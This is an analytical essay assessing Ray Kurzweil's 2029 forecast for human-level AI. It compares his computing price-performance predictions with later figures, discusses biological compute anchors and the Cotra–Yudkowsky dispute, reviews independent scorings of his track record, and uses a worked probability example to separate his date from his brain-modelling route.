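Kurzweil's date may look close for several reasons. Cheaper computing may have driven both his forecast and the actual progress. He may have been lucky, or people may be judging him by an easy definition of success. People may also remember him, out of many forecasters, because his date worked out. More than one of these could be true, and only the first gives much credit to his reasoning.

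### Did computing become as cheap as he expected?

Kurzweil expected price-performance to double every year at first, and faster later. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. His graph runs to 2023, so the two books compare as follows:

- Growth by 2023 with one doubling a year: 2¹⁸, or about 262,000-fold
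- Growth he reported: 11,200-fold, or about 13.5 doublings in 18 years
- Actual doubling time: about 16 months
- Shortfall: 262,000 ÷ 11,200, or about 23-fold

Kurzweil was right that prices would keep falling exponentially, but a four-month difference in the doubling time compounds. A personal computer in 2005 could perform a little over 10⁹ calculations per second (cps). With a doubling every 16 months, $1,000 would buy roughly 5 × 10¹³ cps in 2026. That is about 1/200 of the 10¹⁶ cps he expected by about 2020, and $1,000 would not buy that much until about 2036.

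The 2026 estimate is rough, and AI chips can reach higher counts by working with shorter, less precise numbers. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ cps in about 2032, still after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI.

An older hardware forecast missed by more. In 1999, Kurzweil expected an affordable computer in 2019 to perform 20 million billion calculations per second. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, and puts the shortfall at about 1,000-fold. The comparison is harsh because an expensive all-in-one desktop is a poor way to buy raw computing power, but a better choice of machine would not have closed the gap.

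He came much closer with supercomputers, which he expected to reach 10¹⁶ cps by 2010. Japan's K computer did so in November 2011.

Kurzweil could probably have foreseen some of the slowdown in price-performance. For decades, smaller transistors had also used less power, so chips could run faster without overheating. Luu recalls in *futurist predictions* that engineers expected this to end soon, and that lecturers were already discussing it in undergraduate classes when Kurzweil was forecasting ever faster growth. Luu complains that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the price-performance curve and ignored what produced it.

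### Why did the delay matter so little?

The first step of the 2005 argument was that by around 2020, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has. By Kurzweil's own later figures, that prediction is more than a decade late. His date for human-level AI survived because AI developers spent far more than $1,000 on computing instead of waiting for it to become that cheap.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Epoch AI's estimates of what has driven recent progress. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of computing about three times as effective every year. Together, these have increased what the post calls effective compute about 10.7-fold a year.

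Kurzweil's figure for price-performance makes it possible to split this growth into three parts:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.7-fold | 0.75 |
| More spending and longer training runs | 2.1-fold | 1.1 |
| Better algorithms | 3.0-fold | 1.6 |
| Total | 10.7-fold | 3.4 |

The split is approximate because it combines figures from two sources. Still, cheaper computing seems to account for only about a fifth of the recent doublings. It was essential over the longer run, since no company could have afforded today's training runs at 2005 prices. But in the years when AI improved fastest, more spending and better algorithms contributed more.

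Kurzweil expected some of this. AI Impacts notes that he thought worldwide spending on computing would rise from over $100 billion a year to $1 trillion by 2030. But he used that figure to date the Singularity, which he put in 2045. He based his date for human-level AI on how much computing one person could buy for $1,000. He also expected algorithms to improve, though he thought the decisive ones would come from reverse-engineering the brain.

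Hardware arrived late, and heavy spending made up for it. The common explanation, that cheap computing drove both the forecast and the real progress, is therefore only partly right. The forecast was wrong about both the hardware and the spending, and the two errors happened to cancel out.

### The brain as a yardstick

The brain can also serve as a yardstick rather than a blueprint. Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ cps gives a figure for everything a brain does in its first 30 years:

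10¹⁶ cps × 30 years × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds a year ≈ 10²⁵ calculations

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), released in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on how the company trains its models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of the leading AI systems of 2026 may therefore have needed an amount of computing within a factor of ten of the yardstick.

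The striking match is looser than it looks. A reader replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" may leave out the largest models. The reader also noted that an operation count is ambiguous unless it specifies how many bits each number has, because chips can do several times as many operations on short numbers as on long ones.

The units also differ in more basic ways. An operation in a training run is one multiplication or addition, while Kurzweil's "calculations" estimate what a computer would need to do the same job as a brain. His figure also covers balance, digestion and everything else a brain controls, while a language model mostly learns from text and images. A baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas a network starts with random connection strengths.

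The answer also depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's computing speed is used. Moravec's retina calculation gives 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain, which makes 30 years of activity about 10²³ calculations. OpenAI used about that much computing in 2020 to train GPT-3, which was not a human-level AI. With the 10¹⁹ cps that Kurzweil allowed for uploading, the total would be 10²⁸, a hundred times more than most of the 2026 Claude models took to train.

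When computing grows exponentially, as in Kurzweil's 2005 forecast, even errors this large change the predicted date surprisingly little. A hundredfold mistake about the brain moves the date by about nine years if computing doubles every 16 months, and by only about two if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. A forecaster who knows very little about the brain can therefore still get roughly the right decade, provided that computing is what limits AI.

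Kaplan's data also suggest that a measure based on training computation will become less useful. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, because developers had improved the later stage, in which a model learns from rewards.

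### The dispute over biological yardsticks

Yudkowsky attacked this way of forecasting in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". His main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world on a huge scale, and when developers could afford it. According to Alexander's earlier post, *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of such an AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

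Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers work so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much computation one needs from how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would forecast AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought researchers would probably find a new method that made the calculation irrelevant.

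It is also unclear which biological quantity to use. One of Cotra's five anchors was the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations, which is 10²⁰ times the figure for one human lifetime. At one doubling every 16 months, going from the lower figure to the higher would take almost 90 years.

Defenders replied that Cotra had meant to set a rough upper limit, not to pick out a year. If developers can afford a very wasteful way of building AI by some date, a cleverer way can only bring the date forward. This is a good defence of using the method against claims that human-level AI is centuries away, but it does little to justify a particular year such as 2029.

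*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that both sides of the argument were partly right. No new method has replaced neural networks trained on large amounts of data, so Cotra's assumption of smooth, measurable progress has held up better than Yudkowsky expected. The anchors mattered less than critics thought, because the extreme ones roughly cancelled out. But Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come well before the 2050s.

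Cotra's biggest mistake, which had nothing to do with biology, was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200 percent. She had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. When John Crox put the observed growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

That result deserves some caution because Crox knew the growth rates only in hindsight, and the new date agrees with other current forecasts, not with the actual arrival of human-level AI. But the result shows that a forecast with many parts can depend on one or two of them. Kurzweil's depended most on his unexplained ten-year gap between hardware and software.

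In 2005 Kurzweil had a good reason to base his computing estimate on the brain, because he expected engineers to write programs that did what brain regions do. Such programs might well need about as much computing as he estimated. A network that learns by backpropagation works differently, so the same figure doesn't obviously apply. When the route changed, Kurzweil lost much of his justification for the 10¹⁶ estimate behind his date, even if the number turns out to be about right.

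### Did other forecasters reach the same date?

Several people arrived at similar dates with different ideas about the software. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, predicted around then that human-level AI would most likely come in 2025, with an average estimate of 2028.

| Forecaster | Made | Date for human-level AI or beyond | Where the software would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
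| Bostrom | 1998 | By about 2033 | Learning rules and initial structure found in the brain |
| Moravec | 2000 | About 2030 to 2040 | Robots that improve in stages |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | Models of every brain region, combined with other AI methods |
| Legg | About 2010 | 2025 to 2028 | Learning algorithms that can use ever more computing and data |

Of these four, Legg came closest to describing what happened. Yet all the dates fall within about fifteen years of each other, which suggests they depended mostly on the falling price of computing, a factor common to all four forecasts.

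Four similar forecasts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the forecasters read each other's work. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was one of Kurzweil's sources, and Legg has said that Kurzweil's 1999 book helped convince him that computing power and data would both keep growing exponentially.

Yudkowsky rejected forecasts based on the brain's computing power. Yet Alexander notes in a 2022 post that Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. So a person could expect AI at about the same time without estimating the brain's computing power.

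People may also remember only the forecasters who turned out to be right. Suppose 20 forecasters each pick a year at random between 2000 and 2099. Each has a 5 percent chance of landing within two years of the right answer, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If people then forget the others, a lucky guess will look like foresight. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five cases, including Kurzweil's, and famous predictions are not a random sample of all the predictions people made.

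Selection can't fully explain Kurzweil's case, though. He was already one of the best-known AI forecasters in 2005, long before anyone could tell how his date would turn out, and he had bet on it in 2002. He also did not change the date. Luu points out that he did change his forecast for life expectancy. In 2001 he expected remaining life expectancy to be growing by more than a year every year within ten years, and by 2016 he had moved this to 2029.

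Kurzweil's date may seem right because success is loosely defined. He looks most accurate to people who choose a standard between a five-minute chat and his full 2005 definition, and they can choose it after seeing what AI can do.

### How good is his record on other predictions?

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", together 86 percent of the total. He rated another 17 partly correct and three wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier counted 108 predictions in the book and rated 102 of them correct or essentially correct.

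He marked some of his predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true partly because people clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also marked as "essentially correct" some predictions that he expected to come true within a few years, arguing that he had forecast by decade.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised a more independent test. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he reports dividing the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asking nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, rated them more harshly. For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong used 105 statements and 34 volunteers. In *assessing kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told the volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction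 was, so "People will breath oxygen" would count as true.

| Who scored the predictions | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Luu gave Kurzweil a score of 7 percent, using a list of predictions from Wikipedia. The reply *dan luu on futurist predictions* objects that Luu judges track records by an unusual standard. Scores vary widely because they depend heavily on how the predictions are marked, but everyone except Kurzweil himself put him below 50 percent.

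Getting 42 percent right is not necessarily a bad result. Most of the predictions were specific and could have failed in many ways, so random guesses would have done much worse. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

The scores are hard to apply to 2029, partly because many of the predictions depend on each other. One reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that a forecaster can turn one idea about faster chips into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and algorithms, which will mostly succeed or fail together. Another reader thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. His forecast for human-level AI fits that pattern. Hardware is slower than he expected and there are no nanobots, but programs have advanced nearly on his schedule.

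An older set of forecasts suggests that computing is easier to predict than most subjects. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technology predictions for the year 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright later asked eight experts to assess them. They judged that fewer than half were good predictions that had come true in time, but for computers and communications the share was about 80 percent. Trends in computing have been unusually steady, so a forecaster who relies on them can do well on dates without being equally good at predicting brain research.

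Kurzweil graded his own predictions, which also made it harder for him to notice that the route was failing. In his 2010 essay, he wrote that brain-scanning resolution was still doubling every year, but functional MRI was improving at about a quarter of that rate.

Some people have suggested that most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If he is usually right but ten years early, human-level AI would arrive in 2039. If change takes twice as long as he expects, his 1999 forecast would come true in 2059. AI progress since 2022 makes both dates look late, so his AI forecast is doing better than his usual record suggests.

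### What would a correct date prove?

A forecast with two parts is awkward to score. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's assessors marked the first half false and the second true, then wondered why such an obvious statement should earn a point. Averaging the two marks would make the prediction half right and hide the failure of its more interesting half.

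It is better to score the date and the route separately. Armstrong and Sotala sort AI predictions by type. They class the claim that people could build an AI by scanning and simulating a brain as a "plan", meaning that it will work if somebody decides to do it. By that standard, Kurzweil's plan has not failed, because nobody has carried it out. His forecast that researchers would have the scans and brain models in time did fail.

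A made-up example shows how much the arrival of human-level AI by 2029 would support the brain route. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds as of 2005. In 300 of them, cheap computing and brain research together lead to human-level AI. In 100, cheap computing and training on data do it. In the other 600, progress is slow. Suppose also that human-level AI has an even chance of arriving by 2029 in the worlds that follow either of the first two routes, and a 1 in 20 chance in the slow worlds.

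| | Brain route | Training on data | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds at the start | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Human-level AI arrives by 2029 | 150 | 50 | 30 |
| It arrives, and its builders used no models of brain regions | 3 | 45 | 15 |

A correct date raises the brain route's share from 30 percent to 65 percent, or 150 of the 230 remaining worlds. It also raises the share for training on data from 10 percent to 22 percent, so the brain route is still three times as likely as training on data. The date is evidence against slow progress, but it doesn't help us choose between the two routes that relied on cheap computing.

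The last row adds what people know about how developers build AI, on the assumption that machines almost always use brain models in brain-route worlds and usually don't in the others. The brain route falls to 3 of 63 worlds, or about 5 percent, and training on data rises to 71 percent. Different starting numbers would change the percentages, but not the reason for the reversal.

The example assumes that both routes had the same chance of meeting the date. If brain research had given Kurzweil a reason to expect 2029 rather than 2020 or 2045, a correct date would be evidence for his route. But he based his date mainly on the price of computing, which anyone who expected to train large networks could also have used.

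The brain route could have gained support of its own only from predictions that the rival view did not share. Kurzweil made some, such as that researchers would understand every brain region in detail by about 2025. If they had done so on time, it would have been strong evidence for his route, even if human-level AI had arrived years late.
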